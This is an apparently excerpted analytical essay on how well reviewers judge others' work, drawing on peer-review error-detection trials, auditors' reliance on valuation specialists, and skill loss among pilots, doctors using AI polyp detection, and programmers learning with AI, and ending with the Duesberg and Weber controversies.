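Researchers at the University of Wisconsin recreated the NIH's grant review process and examined how 43 reviewers rated the same group of 25 applications. The reviewers disagreed, and the university titled its summary *Reviewers of NIH Grants Cannot Distinguish the Good from the Great*. Disagreement among the reviewers can't establish this, because some of them may have recognised the great applications while others did not.

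Evidence about later success supports the headline more directly. Lab Manager reports that Arturo Casadevall and his colleagues looked at grants that NIH reviewers had ranked in the top 20%. The highest-ranked projects were hardly more likely than those near the 20th percentile to become the most cited. The researchers concluded that peer review could separate the top 20% from the bottom half but could not make fine distinctions near the top.

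Studies of this kind have trouble measuring false alarms, where reviewers reject good projects. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects. An excellent project that nobody carries out will never be cited, so these studies may miss a reviewer's worst rejections.

### Planted errors

Researchers measure how well reviewers detect errors by inserting some into a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer finds. In a trial reported in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, Fiona Godlee and colleagues introduced eight areas of weakness into a paper that a medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight, and nobody commented on more than five.

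Godlee and colleagues also hid the authors' names from some reviewers, required some to sign their reports, and did not tell one group that it was in a study. None of this made a significant difference to how many weaknesses the reviewers found. Knowing who the authors were seems not to have helped these reviewers find errors, which is encouraging for anyone reviewing AI-produced work.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They used three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, they put nine major and five minor errors into each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, missing 71% and 67% respectively.

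The error the reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that chance alone had not decided which patients received which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The reviewers were less reliable on errors about a study's context. Biased randomisation looks much the same in heart disease as in asthma, so a reviewer from another specialty can recognise it, which is a modest example of technical referred expertise.

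The pattern also appears outside the *BMJ*. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* wrote a fictitious manuscript full of major and minor errors and sent it to 203 reviewers, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2013). *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) reports that *Annals* reviewers detected planted flaws about as well as reviewers at a large general medical journal and a small Scandinavian one.

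These high miss rates are compatible with Boudreau's conclusion that peer review is fairly good at filtering out unacceptable work, because a reviewer can reject a terrible paper after finding just one of its errors. If she has a 29% chance of finding each of nine major errors, and the chances are independent, she will find at least one of them 95% of the time. If the paper has only one major error, she will find it 29% of the time. Real reviewers varied more than this calculation assumes, so the 95% is probably too high. Even so, peer review could be good at filtering out very bad papers while missing many that have a single serious mistake.

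The trials were a poor test of false alarms, because all the papers contained serious errors. Schroter and colleagues gave two groups of reviewers different kinds of short training and compared them with an untrained group. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in biology publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors at first, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. That was appropriate for these papers, but it could be harmful if they also became stricter with sound ones.

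Other research on training has found little benefit. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports. In two of the comparisons, reviewers received the editor's rating of their review. A rating does not identify the errors a reviewer missed, so these trials did not test whether pointing out those errors would help.

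None of the planted-error trials compared specialists in a paper's subject with reviewers whose expertise was more distant. Li, and separately Boudreau and colleagues, measured this distance but did not count known errors. These studies make it plausible that specialists find more errors than other scientists do, but none of them measured how many more.

### Age and years of reviewing

Callaham and Tercier tested whether experienced reviewers write better reviews, as they should if people improve at judging by doing it. They studied 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Editors had rated each review from 1 to 5. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project did not predict better ratings. Reviewers who had finished their medical training within the past ten years did slightly better than those who had finished earlier,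 though the paper is inconsistent about whether this held after adjusting for other differences.

Even using all the reviewers' characteristics together, the researchers could hardly predict who would write a good review. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, their statistical model would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One reason may be that the journal had already stopped using its worst reviewers. Only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory, which left few bad ones to predict.

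Earlier studies also tended to find that younger reviewers wrote better reviews. In a 1998 study of reviews for the *BMJ*, Nick Black and colleagues found that reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better ones. But these two characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality. An early report of the work, in the 1997 abstracts, shows scores falling between the ages of 30 and 50 and then levelling off. It nevertheless concludes, apparently by mistake, that older reviewers are better.

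Comparing reviewers of different ages can't show whether anyone declines, because the younger ones may have had better statistical training. Callaham and McCulloch avoided this problem by following the same reviewers over 14 years. EASE's *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011) reports that most reviewers' ratings fell slowly but steadily.

This decline may have causes other than worse judgement. Senior researchers have more demands on their time, and a reviewer who spends an hour on a paper instead of three will probably write a less thorough report. Editors may also have come to expect more. Their ratings do not directly measure agreement, prediction or detection, since an editor can admire a clear and constructive review that misses the paper's main error. The ratings also do not support the idea that years of reviewing make someone better at it. Practice may not help much because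 reviewers seldom find out what they missed, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Experience does seem to teach reviewers about their community. In another study from the 1997 abstracts, journals removed authors' names from manuscripts and asked reviewers whether they could guess who wrote them. Reviewers who could not had spent fewer years reviewing and published fewer papers. The more experienced reviewers had apparently learned who was working on what, which is part of what Collins learned from the physicists. This knowledge could help them judge a paper's importance, but it can also undo the protection against favouritism that hiding names provides.

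None of these studies separates active researchers from people who have stopped doing research. Black's comes closest, because it recorded whether reviewers were currently research investigators. Callaham and Tercier report that this made no difference to review quality. But people who were not current investigators could have given up research or never led any, and combining them could hide a difference. Callaham and Tercier asked whether reviewers had ever led a funded project, which doesn't distinguish someone currently leading one from someone who last did so 20 years earlier.

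## Auditors who rely on valuation specialists

An auditor has to sign an opinion on a company's accounts, which may include figures she could not have worked out herself. One such figure can be the fair value of an asset, roughly the price it would fetch in an ordinary sale. She can look up the price of a share that trades every day, but the company has to estimate the value of a private toll bridge or an oilfield, often with help from a valuation specialist. The auditor must then decide whether the estimate is reasonable, and she may bring in her own specialist.

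Auditors are experts in accounting, but few have worked as valuers. They learn about valuation partly by talking to valuers and reading their reports, so in that field they are closer to interactional experts than to contributory ones. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. Its staff acknowledge in *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) that an auditor typically lacks the specialist's expertise and may not have full access to the specialist's work. The auditor is still responsible for evaluating that work, and detailed rules set out how to do so.

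### Three ways to test an estimate

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the American standard on auditing estimates, an auditor can test the company's process, develop an independent estimate, compare the company's estimate with later events, or combine these approaches. The international standard, ISA 540 (Revised), in the version published by Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), offers the same choice.

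To test the company's process, she examines its method, its data and its significant assumptions. An assumption is significant if, for example, a small change in it would greatly change the estimate, or if management could easily manipulate it. For a toll bridge, she might compare the traffic data with toll receipts, recalculate the spreadsheet and ask why the company expects traffic to grow. She also has to check that the assumptions are consistent with those the company uses elsewhere. Without being a valuer, she could notice that the valuation assumes traffic will grow by 2% a year while the maintenance budget assumes no growth, and ask the company to explain the difference.

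An auditor needs much more valuation knowledge to build an independent estimate, because she has to justify any method or assumption she chooses herself. A specialist can help most with this task.

Checking an estimate against later events requires the least expertise from the auditor. If the company sells the bridge two months after its financial year ends, the price is good evidence of what the bridge was worth. This is an outcome check, which tests work by its result, so the auditor doesn't need to follow how anyone made the estimate. But the price has to reflect conditions at the year end, and the PCAOB warns that conditions are more likely to have changed as time passes. Many companies also never sell the asset, or sell it long after the auditor has signed the audit report.

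ISA 540 requires auditors to review how a company's earlier estimates turned out, so events that come too late for one audit can still inform the next. Journal referees seldom get this kind of feedback. However, the review is meant to identify risks in the current year, not to question earlier judgements that were appropriate given the information available at the time. And if a valuation depends on decades of toll income, it may be decades before anyone can tell that it was wrong. IOSCO (2026), the international organisation of securities regulators, has asked for more guidance on how auditors should carry out these reviews.

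### How half a percentage point changes a valuation

Suppose the bridge will earn $10 million next year and management expects this cash flow to grow by 2% a year indefinitely. Money received later is worth less than money received now, so valuers reduce each future payment using a discount rate, which reflects the risk and what investors could earn elsewhere. If C is next year's cash flow, r the discount rate and g the growth rate, the value of the bridge is

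C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = C/(r − g),

as long as r is greater than g. At a discount rate of 8%, the bridge is worth 10/0.06, or $166.7 million. At 8.5%, it is worth 10/0.065, or $153.8 million. Half a percentage point has removed $12.8 million.

Auditors compare differences like this with materiality, the size of error that could affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. If materiality is $5 million, the difference is about two and a half times that. The overstatement would stay below $5 million only if the right discount rate were less than a fifth of a percentage point above management's.

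The value is so sensitive because it depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which is only six points. Lowering the growth forecast from 2% to 1.5% has exactly the same effect as raising the discount rate by half a point. An auditor who understands this can put more effort into checking the growth forecast against traffic records and leave the discount rate to a specialist.

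Small changes also add up. The table shows what happens if management has been slightly optimistic about each assumption.

| More cautious assumption | Value ($ million) | Reduction ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None (management's figures) | 166.7 | – |
| Cash flow of 9.75 million, not 10 million | 162.5 | 4.2 |
| Growth of 1.85%, not 2% | 162.6 | 4.1 |
| Discount rate of 8.15%, not 8% | 162.6 | 4.1 |
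| All three | 154.8 | 11.9 |

None of these differences reaches $5 million on its own, so an auditor who tested each assumption separately might accept all three. Together they overstate the bridge by more than twice the threshold. For this reason, AS 2501 requires her to evaluate the significant assumptions in combination as well as individually. ISA 540 also requires her to consider whether individually reasonable judgements suggest management bias.

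A specialist may not be able to narrow the range of values enough. Suppose he tells the auditor that any discount rate from 7.5% to 8.5% would be reasonable. The bridge could then be worth anything from $153.8 million to $181.8 million, a range of $28 million. AS 2501 requires such a range to include only reasonable outcomes and to be supported by enough evidence, but it sets no maximum width. An auditor who accepts every figure in a wide range will have few false alarms but probably many misses. To narrow the range to $5 million, the specialist would have to know the right discount rate to within about a fifth of a percentage point, and he probably can't be that precise.

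Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, showed that small changes in the inputs to real companies' estimates can move a reported value by many times materiality. Cannon and Bedard (2017), in *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*, asked auditors about difficult valuations they had worked on and found that the uncertainty often exceeded materiality. More expertise would not remove this uncertainty, because the valuers don't know the answer either. The company can at least tell readers how uncertain the figure is, but IOSCO reports that some of its members still see generic wording where the accounting rules require specific assumptions and sensitivity analyses.

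Even a sale does not always settle the matter. If the company sold the bridge for $150 million three months after the year end, management's figure would look $16.7 million too high. But if the return investors demand had risen by half a percentage point in the meantime, management's own model would now give $153.8 million, leaving only $3.8 million unexplained, which is below the threshold. The auditor would therefore need to know how discount rates had changed before she could use the price.

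### What the rules require of the auditor

The rules depend on whom the specialist works for. A company's specialist helps prepare the accounts, while an auditor's specialist helps test them. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers specialists an audit firm hires from outside.

Under AS 1210, the senior auditors first assess the specialist's credentials, experience and reputation, and any ties to the company that could affect the specialist's objectivity. They then agree with the specialist on who will test the data, assumptions and methods. Later, they check that the specialist's conclusions fit the specialist's own results, the other evidence and what they know about the company. If the conclusions conflict with any of these, or if the specialist had no reasonable basis for a significant assumption, the auditors must do more work or ask the specialist to do it.

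An auditor could take most of these steps without understanding valuation very well, since they involve judging the specialist or comparing his report with something else. ISA 620, the international standard on auditors' experts, is more demanding. It requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert's significant assumptions and methods are relevant and reasonable (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board [IAASB], 2026), which she could not do without understanding some of the language of valuation. According to the AUASB's text, her familiarity with an expert's field also affects how she tests the work of an expert employed by the company. An auditor therefore seems to need some interactional expertise to meet these requirements, although they do not specify how much.

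PCAOB staff advise that an auditor need not redo the work of a company's specialist or check that it meets every technical requirement of his field. How much evidence she needs depends on the risk of a material error, the importance of the specialist's work, his ability, and how far the company can influence him. In one of the staff's examples, an experienced engineer estimates an oil company's reserves. Much of his pay depends on the company's earnings, and he reports to its chief financial officer, so the auditor has to examine his data, assumptions and methods more closely. She can do less to check the work of an experienced actuary from a highly regarded firm that has no other ties to the company.

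This seems a sensible way to divide limited time, but it makes the review of the work depend on the auditor's judgement of the specialist. The auditor is less likely to find an honest mistake by the well-regarded actuary than one by the oil company's engineer.

Newer rules put even more weight on the expert's suitability. The *Technical Overview* (2025) from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) summarises its standard on external experts. An auditor must ask the expert for written information about matters such as financial interests, business relationships and contingent fees. She may not use the work if she finds that the expert lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity, or if she cannot tell. The IAASB has added a similar ban to ISA 620 for experts who fail her evaluation. AS 1210 already bars auditors from using a specialist with too little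 skill, but it lets them use one whose objectivity is in doubt if they do extra testing.

It is hard to see how an auditor without valuation expertise can fully comply with the ban on using experts whose competence she cannot determine. To assess a valuer's competence from his work, she would need much of the knowledge she is hiring him for. In practice she will probably rely on his qualifications, experience and reputation.

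The new international rules are compulsory for audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, which for most companies with calendar-year accounts means the 2027 audit, though IESBA encourages accountants to adopt its standard early. The PCAOB's rules on specialists have applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, according to its project history, *Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists*. ISA 540 (Revised) has applied to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019, and the IAASB (2026) launched a survey in February as part of a review of how well the standard works.

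### How auditors work with specialists

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed experienced auditors about how they test estimates. The auditors mostly tested management's process and tended to verify its parts one at a time instead of questioning the estimate as a whole.

An auditor could check the toll bridge's valuation carefully in this way and still get it wrong. She might confirm the traffic figures from toll receipts, the growth rate from management's forecast, the discount rate with a specialist and the arithmetic with a calculator. Meanwhile the government might be building a free bridge two miles upstream. She could see that this mattered without knowing any valuation theory, but none of her four checks would have made her think of it. Reviewers for the *BMJ* were similarly weak at catching errors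 about a study's context.

Bringing in a specialist can make this worse if it splits the relevant knowledge between two people. The specialist may know how a competing bridge should affect the valuation but not that one is being built, while the auditor may have read about the new bridge but assume that the specialist has allowed for it. AS 1210 requires auditors to tell the specialist about the company and its environment where that could affect the specialist's work, but this helps only if the auditor realises that the new bridge is relevant.

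In *When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations of and Judgments about Complex Estimates?*, Emily Griffith (2018) looked at what auditors gain from specialists. A problem representation is the auditor's mental picture of what the estimate depends on. An auditor who reads that 8% is an acceptable discount rate could simply file the report, or she could learn from it that the value depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, and go back to test the growth forecast more thoroughly. She would be relying on the specialist in either case, but learning what the value depends on would make her better at questioning the estimate.

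In *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, Griffith (2020) drew on interviews with auditors and valuation specialists. She describes auditors deferring to specialists on some matters but also editing the specialists' work to fit the audit team's view. Deferring leaves the specialists' mistakes in place, and editing can remove their valid objections.

Some editing of a specialist's work is legitimate, because the specialist may have misunderstood an accounting rule, on which the auditor is the expert, or raised a concern that other evidence answers. But the auditor has the final say despite knowing less about valuation. When Collins argued with Barish about noise in LIGO, the decision remained with Barish, the practitioner. In an audit, by contrast, a specialist who doubts the discount rate has to persuade an auditor who may not fully follow the reasons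 and has a deadline to meet.

### What inspectors find

Audit regulators inspect a selection of finished audits each year. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) collects results from regulators in 52 jurisdictions for the six largest international audit networks. A finding means the auditor fell significantly short of the auditing standards. Inspectors made at least one finding in 47% of audits of listed companies and similar organisations in 2014, 26% in 2022 and 35% in 2025. The 2025 figure is 292 of 836 audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*.

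Estimates are among the areas where audit inspectors report the most findings. According to IOSCO, inspectors had findings on estimates in about 16–22% of the audits they examined over the five years to 2025. The rate was lower than in the five years to 2020, before ISA 540 (Revised) could have had much effect. The new standard may explain the improvement, but other things changed too, including the mix of audits that regulators inspected.

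The results for the four largest American firms look much better. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. These figures cover all areas of an audit, not just estimates. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

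CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that improvement sped up as the deficiency rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow down. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the 2025 results also came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection programme. Inspectors, like auditors, judge other people's work, so they too miss some deficiencies. If the audits had stayed as they were in 2023 and inspectors had found only a third as many of the deficient ones, the reported rate would have fallen from 26% to about 9%. The figures neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

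None of these percentages measures how often auditors miss errors. Inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and an auditor can fail that test even when the accounts are correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The Center represents the audit industry, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the point is fair. But a company restates its accounts only if someone discovers the error. When a bridge could reasonably be worth anything from $154 million to $182 million, it would be very hard to prove that $175 million was wrong.

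### Missing knowledge and weak incentives

An inspection finding also does not show why the auditor fell short. She may not have known that an assumption was wrong, or she may have had doubts and not pursued them. The company pays her firm's fees, its managers want the accounts out on time, and challenging an estimate can mean weeks of argument about something nobody can prove.

A hypothetical example shows why the cause of missed misstatements matters. Suppose 100 estimates are materially too high, and auditors and their specialists recognise 70 of these but insist on a correction in only 40. The miss rate is 60%, and half of the misses are due to missing knowledge. If better training enabled them to recognise all 100 but they were no more willing to insist, they would correct about 57, and the miss rate would fall to about 43%. If they still recognised only 70 but insisted every time, it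 would fall to 30%. In this case, hiring better specialists would help less than getting auditors to act on what their specialists already tell them.

The research suggests that auditors fail to challenge estimates properly partly because some do not understand what an estimate depends on and partly because of institutional pressures, but it does not show how much each cause contributes. Lack of knowledge does not explain why an audit team would remove a sound objection from a specialist's report, since the team already had the knowledge. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous attribute piecemeal checking partly to these pressures, which include the auditing standards and the inspections themselves. A file showing that the auditor tested every assumption is easy to defend to an inspector or a court. An independent estimate is riskier. If it comes out $12 million below management's figure and she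 accepts management's figure anyway, she has created evidence against herself.

The threat of a penalty therefore gives auditors a reason to challenge management, but also a reason to choose the tests that are easiest to document. That threat has recently weakened in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. It is too early to know whether auditors have become less careful as a result. The fall in inspection findings can't answer that question, because the PCAOB produces both the inspection and the enforcement figures.

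IESBA also warns that an accountant may come to doubt an expert's competence only after the expert has done a large part of the work, and may then feel pressure to accept it because rejecting it would be expensive. This pressure should be weaker if an AI system produced the valuation, because redoing it could take only minutes. But that speed also makes it easier for a manager to keep adjusting his instructions until the system produces a value he likes. The auditor would see only the last version, with a plausible reason for each assumption, so she should ask how many other versions there were.

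## Whether judgement outlasts hands-on practice

Few auditors have worked as valuers, but McCreary wrote code for 25 years before he stopped. How well he will judge code in 2036 depends on what happens to his knowledge by then. He may forget things through disuse. He may remember everything but fall behind as programming changes. He may also lose contact with other programmers and no longer hear which tools they have come to distrust. People tend not to distinguish these conditions when they call someone rusty, and they often group that person with people who have never practised.

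A person can be in one of these conditions without the others. A retired Latin teacher may forget a great deal, but Latin has hardly changed since she retired. A programmer who maintains the same old payroll system gets plenty of practice while falling further behind the field. Each condition should also cause a reviewer to make different mistakes.

| Condition | Judging familiar kinds of work | Judging newer kinds of work | Likely remedy |
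|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Misses more flaws, mainly those she has to recall unprompted | Much the same | Some renewed practice |
| Outdated knowledge | Little or no harm | Misses new kinds of flaw and rejects sound new methods | Learning what has changed |
| Loss of contact | Little harm at first | Cannot tell which new methods practitioners trust | Talking to practitioners again |
| Never having practised | Misses flaws that practitioners know from experience | Much the same | Practice, or perhaps reviewing with feedback |

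Losing contact with a field probably harms judgement mainly because knowledge goes out of date. The harm should be worst for special interactional experts, who can keep their practice language current only by talking with practitioners, though Collins and Evans say this still needs testing.

Researchers could separate the effects of disuse from those of outdated knowledge by giving former programmers two sets of code with planted errors, one in the style of their working years and one recent. Disuse should make them miss more errors in both sets, while outdated knowledge should make them miss more mainly in the recent code and also flag correct code there as wrong. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, and most research on lost practice measures what people can still do rather than how well they judge.

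### Recognition and recall

A programmer has to recall what to write, whereas a reviewer can often rely on recognising what is already written. The best evidence on how long each ability lasts comes from languages. For *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had used it so little since then that practice had no detectable effect on how much they remembered. Their knowledge fell quickly for three to six years, then held steady for up to 30 years before declining again. People with more training and better grades retained more.

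School Spanish changes very little, so the losses Bahrick measured were almost entirely due to disuse. If McCreary's knowledge of programming followed the same curve, most of his forgetting would be over by about 2032, and he would keep what remained for decades. He also had far more training than a school pupil gets. But the Spanish that Bahrick's subjects remembered was still correct, while some of what McCreary remembers about programming may not be.

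Conway, Cohen and Stanhope point out that Bahrick's subjects retained more on recognition tests than on recall tests. Bahrick and Phelps (1987) examined the same difference in 35 people who had learned 50 English–Spanish word pairs eight years earlier. Bahrick (1993) reports that they recalled 6–15% of the words and recognised 71–83%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because people who had never studied the words still got 62% right on the recognition test. If learners did no better than that on words they had forgotten, they recognised 24–55% of the words from memory, about four times as many as they could recall.

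Research on language attrition, the loss of a language that people use less than they once did, fits this pattern. Spanish-speaking immigrants to the United States can remain better at recognising words and understanding speech in Spanish than in English for decades, even after listing words in a category has become easier in English.

None of these tests asked people to judge a piece of Spanish writing, and finding errors takes more than recognition. A former programmer may see at once that a line compares two dates the wrong way round. But if the program never checks whether a user has permission to open a file, there is no faulty line to recognise, and she has to recall that the check should be there. Disuse should therefore make omissions harder to find than visible mistakes. A checklist would remind her what to look for, provided someone keeps it up to date.

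### Airline pilots

Flying combines physical and mental skills, which seem to fade at different rates. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and then stopped them flying for four months (described in Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well afterwards, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

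Casner's team tested whether automation had a similar effect on pilots who were still flying. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had nearly 18,000 hours' experience on average, in a simulator and switched off some of the automatic systems. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) off, yet the group's hand-flying was mostly sound.

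The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation.

The pilots made these errors while working out and following a route themselves, so the errors do not show how well the pilots would have spotted a mistake in a route that the computer had planned. Another part of the experiment came closer to testing judgement. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then introduced a lagging altimeter, a wrong heading and false airspeed readings. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, a miss rate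 of 2% if a remark counts as finding the error.

The pilots' next steps were less reassuring. Other working instruments in the cockpit would have revealed the altimeter and heading faults, but in 11 of 32 cases the pilots did not appear to consult them. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. A code reviewer makes a similar mistake when she notices that a change looks odd but approves it anyway. Her record would show a missed error even though she was still able to notice it.

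Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors, with differences in mind-wandering accounting for about 30% of the variation in errors. They suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work closely and had lost skill as a result, but inattentive people may simply make more mistakes. The study could not measure how much skill anyone had lost, because it did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who still navigated by hand.

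If the researchers are right, supervising can preserve a skill, but only if the supervisor works through the task alongside the machine. McCreary did something like this when he read every line the AI system produced, which he no longer does.

### Doctors who search with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. AI systems can now mark suspected polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). That study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Working without AI, they found an adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards.

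One cannot calculate the miss rate from a detection rate without knowing how many patients had adenomas. If 40% had them in both periods, the doctors would have missed 29% of the affected patients before AI arrived and 44% afterwards, which is a serious decline. But if only 31.5% of the later patients had adenomas, the detection rate would have dropped by the same amount with no change in the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients is a real possibility. They adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but the review lists seasonal variation and trends over time as other possible explanations.

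Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
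| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group, but a small loss remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp ranging from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Among the less experienced, ordinary learning over more than a year could have hidden some deskilling, and three of them performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase.

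Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would help a doctor who can go back to working unaided, but not someone who keeps using AI and has to check its work every day.

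Searching for polyps is closer to evaluative judgement than flying a route is, because the doctor has to notice something wrong in what she sees. But neither study tested how well doctors judge the AI's output, for example by asking which of its marks were false. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses the Polish result in a review of clinical reasoning, but Budzyń and colleagues counted the procedures in which doctors found adenomas and did not test the doctors' reasoning. The doctors had also never given up hands-on practice, since they still controlled the camera while the AI took over part of the looking. A programmer who writes her own code but lets an AI system review it could similarly lose some of her ability to find errors.

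In Norway, the less experienced doctors recorded more polyps than their senior colleagues in every phase. They may have searched more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps, and the two groups saw somewhat different patients. Pedersen and colleagues cite two other studies in which trainees found more adenomas than consultants. As with the older journal reviewers whose ratings declined, it is hard to tell whether the senior doctors had lost skill, had fallen behind on current practice or were in more of a hurry.

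### New programmers who learn with AI

People who learn a trade with AI may never get the practice that McCreary had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that learners in controlled experiments have repeatedly performed better while using AI but no better, or even worse, when later working without it. The result depends heavily on how learners use AI. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Data on everyday use show what people accomplish with AI, which is weak evidence of what they have learned.

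These experiments also mostly test people's ability to do the work rather than judge it. A learner who has an AI system write her programs may become worse at writing them herself, but if she spends the time she saves looking for faults in its code, she could become a better reviewer. If she just accepts the code, she will probably not improve at either. An experiment that tests only her unaided programming cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

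*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, gives some reason to worry. Most of them thought they learned less deeply with AI than through reading, research and trial and error. One described the older way as having to "keep debugging to see the behavior". Debugging is how programmers discover that code they trusted was wrong. But the study didn't test how well the developers could review code, and people may misjudge how deeply they have learned.

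The juniors' contact with practitioners had also changed. In 12 of 13 accounts, AI had replaced senior colleagues for questions about syntax, choice of library and implementation. The juniors still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and overall system design. They may therefore be losing less than a count of conversations would suggest, since documentation could often have answered the questions that AI has taken over. But a senior who explains why a library is unreliable also passes on part of the practice language, which a junior who never asks about libraries may not hear.

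### Eminent scientists and outdated knowledge

Peter Duesberg, a professor of molecular and cell biology at the University of California, Berkeley, had a distinguished career studying viruses that cause cancer. In 1987 he argued that there was little evidence that HIV caused AIDS. According to *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT* (De Saille, 2017), his reasons included that most people exposed to HIV had no symptoms and that patients seemed to carry too little of the virus to make them ill. Many scientists were open to these ideas at first. According to Times Higher Education's *Unconventional thinkers or recklessly dangerous minds?*, most of them considered the debate over once antiretroviral drugs had revived patients who were close to death. Duesberg kept to his position. Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, supported him in a foreword to his book, quoted in The New York Review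 of Books.

In 2000 Mbeki invited Duesberg and other dissenters to join an advisory panel alongside mainstream AIDS experts. The two sides could not agree, so the panel's report often gave competing recommendations. The dissenters wanted South Africa to suspend all HIV testing. De Saille cites an estimate that about 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 for lack of adequate treatment, though Mbeki and others dispute the figure.

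Collins and Evans say that Duesberg's and Mullis's contributory expertise was outdated. (They also call both men Nobel laureates, but only Mullis was.) This is partly convincing for Duesberg. His objections deserved an answer in 1987, and he kept making them after other scientists had answered them. But according to an article on AIDSTruth, a website that opposes AIDS denialism, neither man had ever worked with HIV or AIDS. If so, they were closer to people who had never practised, and Duesberg was applying referred expertise from cancer research. He also can't simply have been unaware of the new evidence, since he spent years arguing about it. The case shows how much harm an eminent scientist's bad judgement can do, but it does not isolate the cause of that bad judgement.

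Joseph Weber's career is easier to interpret, because he kept practising. He invented the bar detector for gravitational waves in the 1960s. *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (Weinel, 2008) describes how he lobbied the US Congress in the early 1990s not to pay for LIGO, claiming that his much cheaper bars were as sensitive as the largest planned interferometers. He had published supporting calculations in 1984, and in 1989 he and an Italian group reported 12 coincidences between their detectors and emissions from a supernova. Other gravitational-wave physicists had already rejected his claims, mostly in conference discussions that were not recorded in print.

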